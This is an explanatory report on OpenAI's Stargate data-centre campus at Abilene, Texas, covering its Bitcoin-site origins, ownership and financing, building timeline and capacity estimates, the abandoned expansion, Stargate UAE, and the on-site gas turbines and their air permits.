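# The Stargate AI data-centre campus at Abilene, Texas

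## What is the Abilene campus, and how did it become the first Stargate site?

The Abilene campus is a group of eight data-centre buildings in Abilene, Taylor County, Texas. The developer Crusoe built them. Oracle, the software and cloud-computing company, rents the buildings and owns the AI chips inside, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the chips. The campus is the first site of Stargate, the programme that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced on 21 January 2025 to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres for OpenAI. Construction had started seven months before the announcement, on land that another company had begun preparing for Bitcoin mining about three years earlier.

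### Data centres and megawatts

An AI data centre is essentially a warehouse full of specialised chips and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies train AI models there and run them for their users. The largest draw as much power as a small city, according to *AI data centers*, an overview page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits.

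A data centre's size is usually given as the most power it can draw at any moment, not the energy it uses over a year. The units are the megawatt (MW), which is a million watts, and the gigawatt (GW), which is a thousand megawatts. The Abilene campus has a capacity of about 1,200 MW, or 1.2 GW, which R&D World conservatively equates with the power demand of 750,000 homes.

Facility power is everything the site can draw, and IT power is the part left for servers and networking after cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares six estimates of Abilene's facility power per building, which range from 139 to 190 MW, and settles on 147 MW. Crusoe reported IT power of 103 MW per building. Across eight buildings, that makes about 1,200 MW of facility power and 824 MW of IT power. The gap is wide partly because Abilene's chillers release heat into the air, which takes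 more electricity than evaporating water.

Crusoe has mixed IT power and facility power in its publicity. In May 2025 it gave "200+ megawatts" for the first two buildings and 1.2 gigawatts for all eight (Crusoe, 2025). The smaller figure looks like IT power (two buildings at 103 megawatts each) and the larger one is facility power, so the later buildings almost certainly don't use far more power than the first two, as a direct comparison would suggest.

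Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, puts the campus's computing capacity at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that all eight buildings were operating by then.

### A site for Bitcoin

Abilene lies on Interstate 20, two and a half hours by road from Dallas and Fort Worth. It had about 121,500 people in 2021, and Taylor County had about 139,000, according to *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021), published by the city's economic development body, the Development Corporation of Abilene (DCOA). The city has several colleges and universities and a great deal of wind power nearby, but little history of very large private investment. In December 2021 the DCOA announced a $2.4 billion project, which it called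 the largest the city and county had ever had. Its president, Misty Mayo, presented the project as a way to diversify the local economy.

The investor was Lancium, an energy technology company from the Houston area. Its plan covered about 800 acres, which the city still had to annex. The site would start at 200 MW and could grow past 1 GW. It would host "Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive applications", with no mention of AI in the announcement. Lancium and its customers were to spend the $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 full-time jobs.

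Bitcoin mining made sense there because of the wind. Abilene is one of the windiest places in Texas, and its wind farms often have to hold back output because supply exceeds demand, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025). Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle for a payment in coins. They can stop at short notice and lose only the coins they would have earned in the meantime. Lancium had software that would make the whole campus a "controllable load resource", a large customer that uses more power when there is plenty and less when the grid runs short.

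Two and a half years later, Lancium had built mostly groundwork. On 18 June 2024 the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) announced that it, the city and the county had amended their agreements with Lancium to allow a larger development. It said Lancium had invested in the land and an electrical substation, and that the project was still in its early stages. It did not identify the new customer.

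A company that wants to open an AI data centre quickly needs a site with a grid connection, and the Bitcoin plan had left one at Abilene. Lancium had a 200 MW substation dating from 2022, which it expanded in 2024. Epoch AI judges that this was enough to power the first two AI buildings. The 1 GW substation for the rest was still unfinished when the first building went into service in September 2025.

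### The first plan for OpenAI

The site's purpose changed in the summer of 2024, in a plan that involved Microsoft. Until then OpenAI had relied on Microsoft's Azure cloud service for computing. On 11 June Oracle (2024) announced that it would work with both companies to extend Azure onto Oracle's own data centres and give OpenAI more capacity. Oracle did not name a site, but Abilene fits the description. Raffetto (2025) reported in *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, that the original plan was for Oracle to lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use.

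Crusoe started on the first two buildings in June 2024, and Epoch AI's satellite images show land clearing from the end of May. On 18 July, Crusoe (2024) announced a 200 MW data centre that it would own and develop on Lancium's site, with plans to expand to 1.2 GW, the full size of today's campus. This was six months before the White House announcement of Stargate.

OpenAI was meanwhile reducing its reliance on Microsoft. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported in 2024 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worried that Microsoft could not deliver servers fast enough to keep OpenAI ahead of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and that OpenAI was negotiating with Oracle for an entire data centre at Abilene. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, recalls that xAI had itself been in line to use the Abilene site until Musk lost patience with the pace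 of building and left to build his own. None of the companies' announcements mention this.

By October the first phase had funding and a tenant. Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to fund two buildings totalling 206 MW and 998,000 square feet. An unnamed "Fortune 100" company had leased the whole project long-term.

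### The White House announcement

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump introduced Larry Ellison of Oracle, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, and Altman. He described Stargate as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion and create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately" (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*). He offered to use emergency declarations to help it get electricity, including from power plants beside the data centres. Son was a little more cautious about the money, saying that SoftBank and its partners would start deploying $100 billion at once, "with a goal of" $500 billion within four years.

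The companies hedged in the same way in writing. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with OpenAI, said the new company "intends to invest" the $500 billion. The initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. The statement said building was already under way, "starting in Texas".

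Ellison told reporters that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were under construction at Abilene, with plans for twenty. Crusoe dates the start of the first two buildings to June 2024 and of the other six to March 2025, so only two were under construction when Ellison spoke. He may have been counting planned buildings, since these eight and two more next door make ten. Fortune (2026) reported that Crusoe is now building those two for Microsoft because OpenAI declined to pursue them.

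Almost immediately, Musk, who helped found OpenAI and has since sued it repeatedly, wrote on X that Stargate's backers "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site.

This was a weak rebuttal because Crusoe and its partners were paying for the site, so its existence was no evidence about SoftBank's finances either way. In *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, published two days after the announcement, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) thought both men were partly right, because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the project but it was under construction anyway. They thought only a first phase was certain, and that this was a portion of the $100 billion.

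That week, *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture*, by Mascarenhas and Efrati, reported the two companies' commitments based on remarks Altman made to colleagues. Press reports put Oracle's and MGX's contributions at about $7 billion each. The total of about $52 billion was roughly half of what Son had said the partners would begin deploying immediately, and they expected to raise the rest from other investors and lenders.

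### Who owns what

Lancium owns the whole site, which it calls the Lancium Clean Campus. According to the DCOA's application for an award from the Texas Economic Development Council (TEDC, 2025), Lancium is also the master developer and leases part of the campus to Crusoe.

The buildings belong to a joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. For the first two, the partners used a forward takeout, in which investors commit in advance to take on the finished building, freeing the developer's own money for the next project. In May 2025 all three agreed to sponsor the other six. JPMorgan Chase arranged the loans. The first was for $2.3 billion, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers that wrongly describes Stargate as a federal government initiative. The only figures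 for the financing as a whole come from the press. The Financial Times, quoted by Siegler, put JPMorgan's two loans at $9.6 billion and the cash from Crusoe and Blue Owl at about $5 billion.

Oracle leases the entire campus. Crusoe and its partners did not name Oracle when they announced the financing in October 2024 and May 2025, but the DCOA did in its award application. The 15-year length of the lease comes from the Financial Times, not the companies. Oracle buys and installs the chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI, which owns neither the buildings nor the hardware. On the published terms, the owners of the buildings depend on Oracle for their rent, and Oracle needs OpenAI's business to make the lease worthwhile.

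SoftBank and MGX are missing from this chain. Both were to own part of Stargate LLC, the joint venture behind the January announcement, with 40% each for SoftBank and OpenAI and smaller stakes for MGX and Oracle. But Stargate LLC had not invested in the Abilene site as of May 2025, according to the Financial Times. A Crusoe spokesperson told Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter very critical of OpenAI, that SoftBank "is not and has not been involved" in funding the construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the seven US sites, lists Oracle as the owner of the hardware at Abilene; SoftBank is due to own the hardware only in Milam County, Texas, and in Ohio. SoftBank does hold the trademark to the Stargate name, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting from July 2025. None of the companies'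 releases on the Abilene financing mention MGX.

SoftBank has an indirect interest in the campus. It agreed in 2025 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, and Siegler guesses that OpenAI pays Oracle largely with SoftBank's money. That would make SoftBank a backer of OpenAI, the campus's customer, but would not give it a share of the campus.

The joint venture seems to have done very little anywhere else either. More than a year after the launch, it had hired no staff and was developing no data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which cites The Information. The name had already taken on a broader meaning by September 2025, when SoftBank (2025), in a joint release with OpenAI and Oracle, described Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". Abilene is plainly a Stargate site in that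 broader sense, but it was never one in the January 2025 sense of a site paid for by a new company called Stargate.

### What the published sums count

At least five dollar figures circulate in connection with Abilene, and they measure different things.

| Sum | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Crusoe, May 2025 | Building the eight-building campus, without Oracle's chips |
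| $31.2 billion | Epoch AI, November 2026 | An estimate for chips, other equipment, buildings, labour and land |
| About $40 billion | Financial Times, May 2025 | Oracle's purchase of Nvidia chips for the site |
| More than $47 billion | DCOA, in its TEDC application, 2025 | "Capital investment" in all eight buildings, with no breakdown |
| $500 billion | OpenAI and SoftBank, January 2025 | The goal for the whole programme, at all sites, over four years |

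The $15 billion figure is the most reliable of these because it describes financing the partners actually arranged. It includes the $3.4 billion first phase, which leaves $11.6 billion for the six later buildings. It also covers 300 MW of on-site power generation, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025).

Epoch AI's $31.2 billion is an estimate based on IT power rather than anyone's accounts. The group applies a standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt to every data centre, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. For Abilene this implies about $21 billion of computing equipment and $10 billion of construction. Both are well below the reported figures of $15 billion for construction and about $40 billion for chips, the latter from Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips for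 OpenAI's US data* (2025), a summary of the Financial Times story.

Part of that difference may come from how people count chips. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, which works out at $100,000 each. A GB200 contains two processors, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry often use the name for a single one. It assumes that Abilene holds about 50,000 single processors per building, or 400,000 in all. If Oracle ordered 400,000 pairs, the price per processor falls to $50,000, close to Epoch AI's rate, but then half the order would not fit at Abilene. This explanation is speculative, and Oracle could settle the question by publishing what it paid.

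The DCOA's $47 billion figure very probably includes the chips, since it is over three times what the joint venture raised to construct the buildings. The DCOA compares it with the first phase's $3.4 billion to show how the project grew. The number of buildings rose fourfold and the money almost fourteenfold, but much of the increase in money probably comes from a change in what the DCOA was counting.

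The $500 billion was for Stargate as a whole, not for Abilene alone. By September 2025 the partners had tied it to 10 GW of capacity across the country, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate a 1.2 GW campus would cost $60 billion, close to the $55 billion total of the reported building and chip costs. The partners counted Abilene towards their total, although the construction money came from Crusoe's joint venture and its lenders, and the first $3.4 billion was in place three months before Stargate was announced.

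## How much of the campus runs, and what has followed from it in Texas and Abu Dhabi?

At least six of the eight buildings were in use by 10 September 2026, with 618 MW of IT power, or three-quarters of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November, but on 20 November Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete". OpenAI turned down a chance to enlarge the campus, and Microsoft took over the expansion. OpenAI is expanding at other sites instead, including one in Abu Dhabi that Iran has threatened to attack.

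### Inside the buildings

The eight buildings have about 4 million square feet of floor space, or half a million each, according to Oracle (2025). The chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center*. They come in racks, tall cabinets that each hold 72, so a building with 50,000 chips needs about 700 racks. Epoch AI thinks Oracle has installed both the B200 and the later B300 versions of the chip.

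All eight buildings are to share one network fabric, according to RCR Wireless News' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*. This matters mostly for training large models, which developers split among tens of thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and slow links leave expensive hardware idle. With a single fabric, OpenAI can in principle use several buildings, or all eight, as one machine.

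### Two years of building

Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, a year after construction started. On 30 September Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase, which consists of two buildings, was "up and running". Probably only one of them was, although RCR Wireless News reported that both were live. Oracle's fact sheet from the same month lists one building as running and seven as under construction. In a satellite image from 26 September, Epoch AI saw neatly parked cars beside Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment beside Building 2.

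The table gives Epoch AI's date for each stage. The evidence for these dates varies a lot in quality.

| Buildings | Running by | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Company announcements and a satellite image |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 206 MW | 255,000 | A completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
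| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | 412 MW | 509,000 | An estimate from images and an Oracle post in April |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | An extrapolation from Building 3 |

The work is behind Oracle's first public schedule. In September 2025 Oracle expected all eight buildings by mid-2026, but by March 2026 the date had moved to the end of that year, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*. That is still very fast for a project of this size. Souders (2026), an Oracle executive, wrote in June in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* that crews had worked nearly 20 million hours so far, with up to 9,000 people on site.

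The six-building figure comes from Clay Magouyrk of Oracle, who told investors on 10 September that Oracle had "delivered" the buildings to the customer. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips are installed and ready to use, since Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI rents computing power, not floor space. That is probably right, but Magouyrk did not say so, and "delivered" could also describe an empty building.

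### How Epoch AI gets its numbers

Oracle and Crusoe announce milestones only occasionally, so most of the detail in between comes from satellite images. The images show when crews clear land, close roofs and install chillers, which at Abilene are rectangular outdoor boxes with 24 fans each. Epoch AI estimates how much heat one unit can remove from its type, size and number of fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the cooling gives an estimate of the power:

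IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site like Abilene, that would mean a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW.

The Abilene figure is better than that because Crusoe disclosed both the IT power and the number of chips per building. The sums are then simple:

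- 8 buildings × 103 MW = 824 MW of IT power
- 8 buildings × 50,000 chips = 400,000 chips, or about 2 kilowatts per chip with its share of the servers and network
- 400,000 chips × about 2.55 = 1.02 million H100-equivalents

The chips at Abilene have a peak speed 2.55 times that of an H100 in calculations that use 8-bit numbers. This ratio comes from data sheets, and real workloads run slower than the peak on both chips.

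Oracle's 618 MW is exactly six times Crusoe's 103 MW per building. This is good evidence that Oracle had delivered six buildings, but weaker evidence of their power, because both companies are probably quoting the same design figure.

Satellite images are less reliable for showing when a building starts operating, since a finished building can look the same whether its racks are running or idle. In its April 2026 survey of the Stargate sites, Epoch AI counted four buildings at Abilene as operational. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, the capacity of only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its start date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May.

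The date for Buildings 7 and 8 is even less certain. On 24 March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI assumed Building 3 had started operating in April, seven months after the September image, so it added seven months to 24 March and estimated early November for Building 8. But Epoch AI's timeline now lists 23 May as Building 3's start date, which would put Building 8's at about 18 November by the same reasoning.

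Oracle's latest statement also suggests a later finish. On 20 November, Oracle wrote, "Our Abilene campus, where Astra-6 was trained, is nearly complete." The remaining work could be minor, and all eight buildings may well be running by now. But until Oracle confirms that the last two are running, 618 MW is the safer figure for the capacity in operation, and 824 MW for the finished campus.

"Astra-6" is evidently GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Oracle mentioned it in passing, in a statement meant to assure investors that the company could pay for its OpenAI contract. Oracle did not say how many chips the training run used or how long it lasted, and did not rule out that OpenAI did some of the work elsewhere. Judging by when Oracle delivered the buildings, the run probably used six at most. Abilene also runs finished models for users, which is called inference.

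### The expansion OpenAI dropped

In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites. Together with Abilene and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, these brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 GW, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank announce five new AI data center sites*. The partners also said they might add 600 MW beside the Abilene campus.

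Work on the extra land began before anyone had signed an OpenAI-backed lease for it. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* dates the first land clearing to November 2025. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) shows that the owner registered a ninth building with the state in December, with 738,382 square feet and an estimated cost of $6.3 billion. That is over three times the average cost of the first eight buildings, but Epoch AI expects the ninth to have over three times the IT power, so the cost per megawatt is about the same.

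On 6 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had abandoned the expansion. Press accounts gave several reasons:

- Negotiations over financing had dragged on, and OpenAI's needs had changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026).
- The new capacity was a year away, and by then OpenAI hoped to have Nvidia's next chips in larger clusters elsewhere, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle says flagship data center expansion on track*.
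- The liquid cooling at Abilene had failed during the winter, according to Particle.news' *Oracle Reaffirms 4.5GW AI Build as Abilene Expansion Lease Falls Through*.

Three days later, Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" in a post on X. It said that it and Crusoe were working "in lockstep", that two buildings were fully operational and that the rest were on track. It added that it had finished leasing a further 4.5 GW for OpenAI (quoted in Capacity's *Oracle and OpenAI abandon Texas AI data centre expansion*).

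This answered claims that the existing campus or the wider OpenAI contract was in trouble, but it did not address the news about the 600 MW lease. Ed Ludlow, one of the Bloomberg reporters, replied that the expansion lease was still not going ahead and that the 4.5 GW agreement was still on track. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, then confirmed that the company had considered expanding Abilene further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

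Katti did not explain the choice, so the reported reasons come only from unnamed sources. The explanation about newer chips fits later events best. In November 2026 Oracle expected to hand over racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, at its next Texas campus within weeks, while Epoch AI does not expect the first expansion building at Abilene to open until September 2027. Financing is also a plausible reason, since Oracle was borrowing heavily to build for OpenAI and announced only in November 2026 that it had all the money it needed.

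The cooling failure has the weakest support, because the claim comes from Particle.news, an aggregator that summarises other outlets' reporting. Only two buildings were running that winter, so a failure could have interrupted work only in those two. Oracle claimed that both were fully operational on 9 March, but engineers could have repaired an earlier failure by then. One repairable fault is unlikely to have decided the future of a project worth billions, though it may have added to OpenAI's doubts.

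### Microsoft next door, OpenAI across the county line

Crusoe now had a site without a tenant. Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about a lease, hoping to keep out its rival AMD's chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 3DTested's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. On 27 March Crusoe announced that Microsoft, which still owned about 27% of OpenAI, would take the site instead.

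The adjoining Microsoft site will have two data-centre buildings and its own 900 MW power plant. Epoch AI projects 672 MW of IT power and, based on dates in state filings, expects the first building to open in September 2027 and the second in November. It also expects Microsoft to install Rubin chips, which would give the two buildings about 1.48 million H100-equivalents of computing power. That is nearly 50% more than all eight of OpenAI's buildings combined, using less electricity.

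Reports of a 2.1 GW complex at Abilene combine OpenAI's campus, at about 1.2 GW, with the 900 MW site next door. The total is close to facility power, though O'Brien calls it "computing capacity". The combined IT power would be about 1.5 GW, of which OpenAI could use only 824 MW.

OpenAI's next large Texas site is just across the county line, in Shackelford County, where the developer Vantage is building ten buildings for Oracle. Vantage puts the site's IT power at 1.4 GW, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power. Oracle said in November 2026 that the site had all its permits. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is building another 1.2 GW in Milam County, north-east of Austin. In April Epoch AI projected that both sites would be complete in late 2028.

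### Stargate UAE

The first Stargate project outside the United States came four months after the White House announcement. On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi covering 10 square miles. The Emirati AI company G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus would provide computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the UAE promised strict measures to stop anyone diverting the chips.

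A week later G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco jointly announced that they would build Stargate UAE inside this campus (SoftBank Group, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). Stargate UAE would have 1 GW of capacity, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. If the 200 MW figure refers to IT power, this first phase would match the first two buildings at Abilene.

The deal also included Emirati money for the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists "UAE investment into U.S. Stargate infrastructure" as one half of the partnership. Accounts of the size of this commitment differ. According to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025), the UAE would match each dollar it invested in the Abu Dhabi campus with a dollar for American AI infrastructure, including Stargate. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build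 giant data center for Stargate* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as promising American infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE". Matching the spending would not necessarily match the capacity, because a gigawatt can cost very different amounts in the two countries.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund, was one of Stargate's first funders and had promised money to the American programme before the UAE made its pledge. It also has close ties to G42 through Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, who controls G42 and chairs MGX. It is unclear whether MGX's earlier commitment counts towards the pledge or comes on top of it.

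None of this money can be traced to Abilene. No Emirati investor appears in the published financing, and MGX's stake was in Stargate LLC, which had put nothing into the site as of May 2025. Emirati money could still reach the campus indirectly through investments in OpenAI, as SoftBank's may. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion in November 2026 (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

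### Abu Dhabi since the war

War between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

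UAE officials are revising the plan for a single 5 GW campus, six people told Reuters, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, September 2026). Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first gigawatt, costing $30 billion, was likely to go ahead at the original site with extra protection. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" but that it kept the details under review, which is consistent with most of these changes.

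The supply of chips looks more secure than the site. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) that the United States cleared the UAE in July 2026 to buy advanced AI chips in large numbers, after the country had helped the American military campaign. The UAE had sought this permission for years.

The first 200 MW had not opened as of the latest report, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (26 October 2026), which still described it as "expected" in 2026. The partners had set that target 17 months earlier, before the war.

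## Where do its electricity and water come from, and at what cost to the grid, the air and the reservoirs?

The campus gets its electricity from the Texas grid and from ten gas turbines on site, which can supply at most 30% of what it needs at full load. Crusoe says the turbines are only for backup, but its permits allow them to run all year. The campus itself probably uses very little water, because its chillers don't evaporate any. The power plants that supply it probably use far more.

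### The grid connection

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. High-voltage lines bring electricity to the campus, where substations lower the voltage for the buildings. Lancium's old 200 MW substation and its new 1 GW one could together supply the campus's 1,200 MW of facility power, but the new one was unfinished in September 2025. A year later, Oracle had delivered six buildings, which can draw about 880 MW. The old substation and the turbines could hardly have supplied that much, so if all six buildings were running at full power, at least part of the new substation must have been working.

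At full load the campus would take about 1.4% of the 85 GW that The Austin Chronicle gives for the whole ERCOT grid in 2024. Oracle (2025) says the campus draws mainly on the region's renewable energy, which is true only in a loose sense. The campus may well use some wind power that would otherwise go to waste, but it also runs on calm nights, and gas, coal and nuclear plants generate most of the state's electricity, according to The Texas Tribune. A long-term contract with a wind farm would make the claim more convincing, but Oracle mentions none.

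No public evidence indicates that the AI campus cuts its power use when the grid runs short, as Lancium had planned for its Bitcoin miners. Stopping would also cost the campus far more than it costs a miner. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Abilene has about $21 billion of computing equipment. Spread over five years, that is roughly $480,000 an hour, whether or not the chips are running. In an emergency, Crusoe could still switch some buildings to the gas turbines, which would relieve the grid as much as shutting those buildings down.

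### The gas plant

The ten turbines have a combined capacity of 360.5 MW and were expected to cost up to $500 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. GE Vernova and Solar Turbines supplied five each. They are simple-cycle turbines, which burn gas to drive a generator and release the hot exhaust. They use more fuel for the same output than plants that make steam from the exhaust, but they are quick to start and install. *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, uses satellite images to date the construction from December 2024 to January 2026.

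Oracle wrote in September 2025 that the plant would "ultimately" provide backup power in place of higher-emission diesel generators. Crusoe later said the turbines would be used only for backup, according to *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, Floodlight's 2026 investigation of data-centre power plants in Texas. But the permit application lists their purpose as "primary and backup power", and Global Energy Monitor does not class them as backup in *Longhorn Data Center power station*, an entry in its worldwide list of gas plants.

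Both descriptions could be right at different times. Cleanview suggests that the turbines may have been the main supply for some training work while the grid connection was growing, and would become backup later. Oracle's use of the word "ultimately" is consistent with this. Floodlight published thermal images of a turbine running in late March 2026, though this could have been a test.

Even as backup, the plant could power only two of the campus's buildings and part of a third. Crusoe also has permits for 62 diesel generators, despite Oracle's remark about avoiding them. Many of these are 2 or 3 MW units, so all 62 might add 120 to 190 MW. In a long blackout, more than half the campus would still have to shut down, but the ability to restart a training run from its last saved copy makes this less serious.

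### Minor permits for a large plant

To build a large source of pollution, a company normally needs a major air permit, which requires an environmental review and public comment. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) also offers quicker approvals for small sources such as dry cleaners. Floodlight found that Crusoe used two of these for the turbines and diesel generators, a "permit by rule" and a "standard permit", neither of which requires public notice.

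These permits allow more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,000 tons of other pollutants a year, but actual emissions depend on how much the turbines run. At full power all year, they would generate about 3.2 million megawatt-hours (MWh). Turbines like these emit roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide per MWh, which gives 1.6 million tons, so the greenhouse gas limit is based on almost continuous running. If Crusoe ran them for only 500 hours a year, they would emit about 90,000 tons.

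A plant this size can still count as a minor source of pollution for its construction permit. The state's file on it, which includes *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), lists the site as a major source of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds. But that label concerns the operating permit, for which the threshold is generally 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The construction permit has a threshold of 250 tons for a plant of this type.

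According to the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*, the Environmental Integrity Project and the Sierra Club argued in April 2025 that some gas plants TCEQ had approved under standard permits were major sources. State rules bar standard permits for major sources, and a cap on emissions can keep a plant out of that category only if the cap is federally enforceable. The groups were writing about plants that serve the grid, but their argument would also apply to Abilene if Crusoe relied on a similar cap.

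### Was it one project or two?

In 2025 Crusoe applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more diesel generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Floodlight that "all of this should have been rolled into one permit". EPA policy is to assess a project as a whole, and the agency's handbooks use the term "sham permits" for minor permits that precede major ones. Kathryn Guerra and James Doty, both former employees of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, agreed that Crusoe should have been required to get a major permit from the start. Guerra, who now works for the watchdog group Public Citizen, said the plant is already there by the time residents can comment.

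TCEQ did not answer Floodlight's specific questions, but said it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules. Guerra also said the agency had resolved 39 of more than 1,400 outstanding enforcement cases in a year. TCEQ replied that it had carried out over 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that low enforcement numbers reflected high compliance.

Whether Crusoe split one project depends on what it was planning in 2024. It announced a 1.2 GW campus that July, but most of the power was to come from the grid, so the announcement doesn't show that it already wanted 41 more turbines. Its turbine orders are more suggestive. According to Cleanview, Crusoe ordered ten GE Vernova turbines in December 2024, twice as many as the first plant has, and 19 more in June 2025. It did not say where they would go.

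The fleet of diesel generators also grew in stages. On 12 March 2025 a Crusoe employee asked TCEQ how to add "some emergency generators" to the pending operating permit, according to e-mails in the state's file. TCEQ's reviewer replied 16 minutes later that this "will not be a problem". Construction of the other six buildings began that month, so the request may simply have followed the campus's growth.

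Crusoe was not unusual in using minor permits. Floodlight counted at least 38 Texas data centres that had received them for on-site power since 2024. More than half estimated their nitrogen oxide emissions at just below the level that would have triggered a fuller review. One near San Antonio estimated 99.8 tons, against a threshold of 100. Residents may get even less notice in future, because a proposed federal rule would give states more power to decide how much notice and public input minor permits require (Martinez, 2026, *Proposed rule could limit Texans’ voice on pollution permits*).

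### The neighbours

Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran with two children, lives on a small ranch about 500 yards from the turbines. She told Floodlight that she learned of the project only after construction began in 2024, when dust began to engulf her home. She described litter along the fences and traffic that sometimes kept her from leaving her driveway. She put the house up for sale but got no offers. Her neighbour Paul Daniel, 81, said nobody had told him about the project until it was too late to leave.

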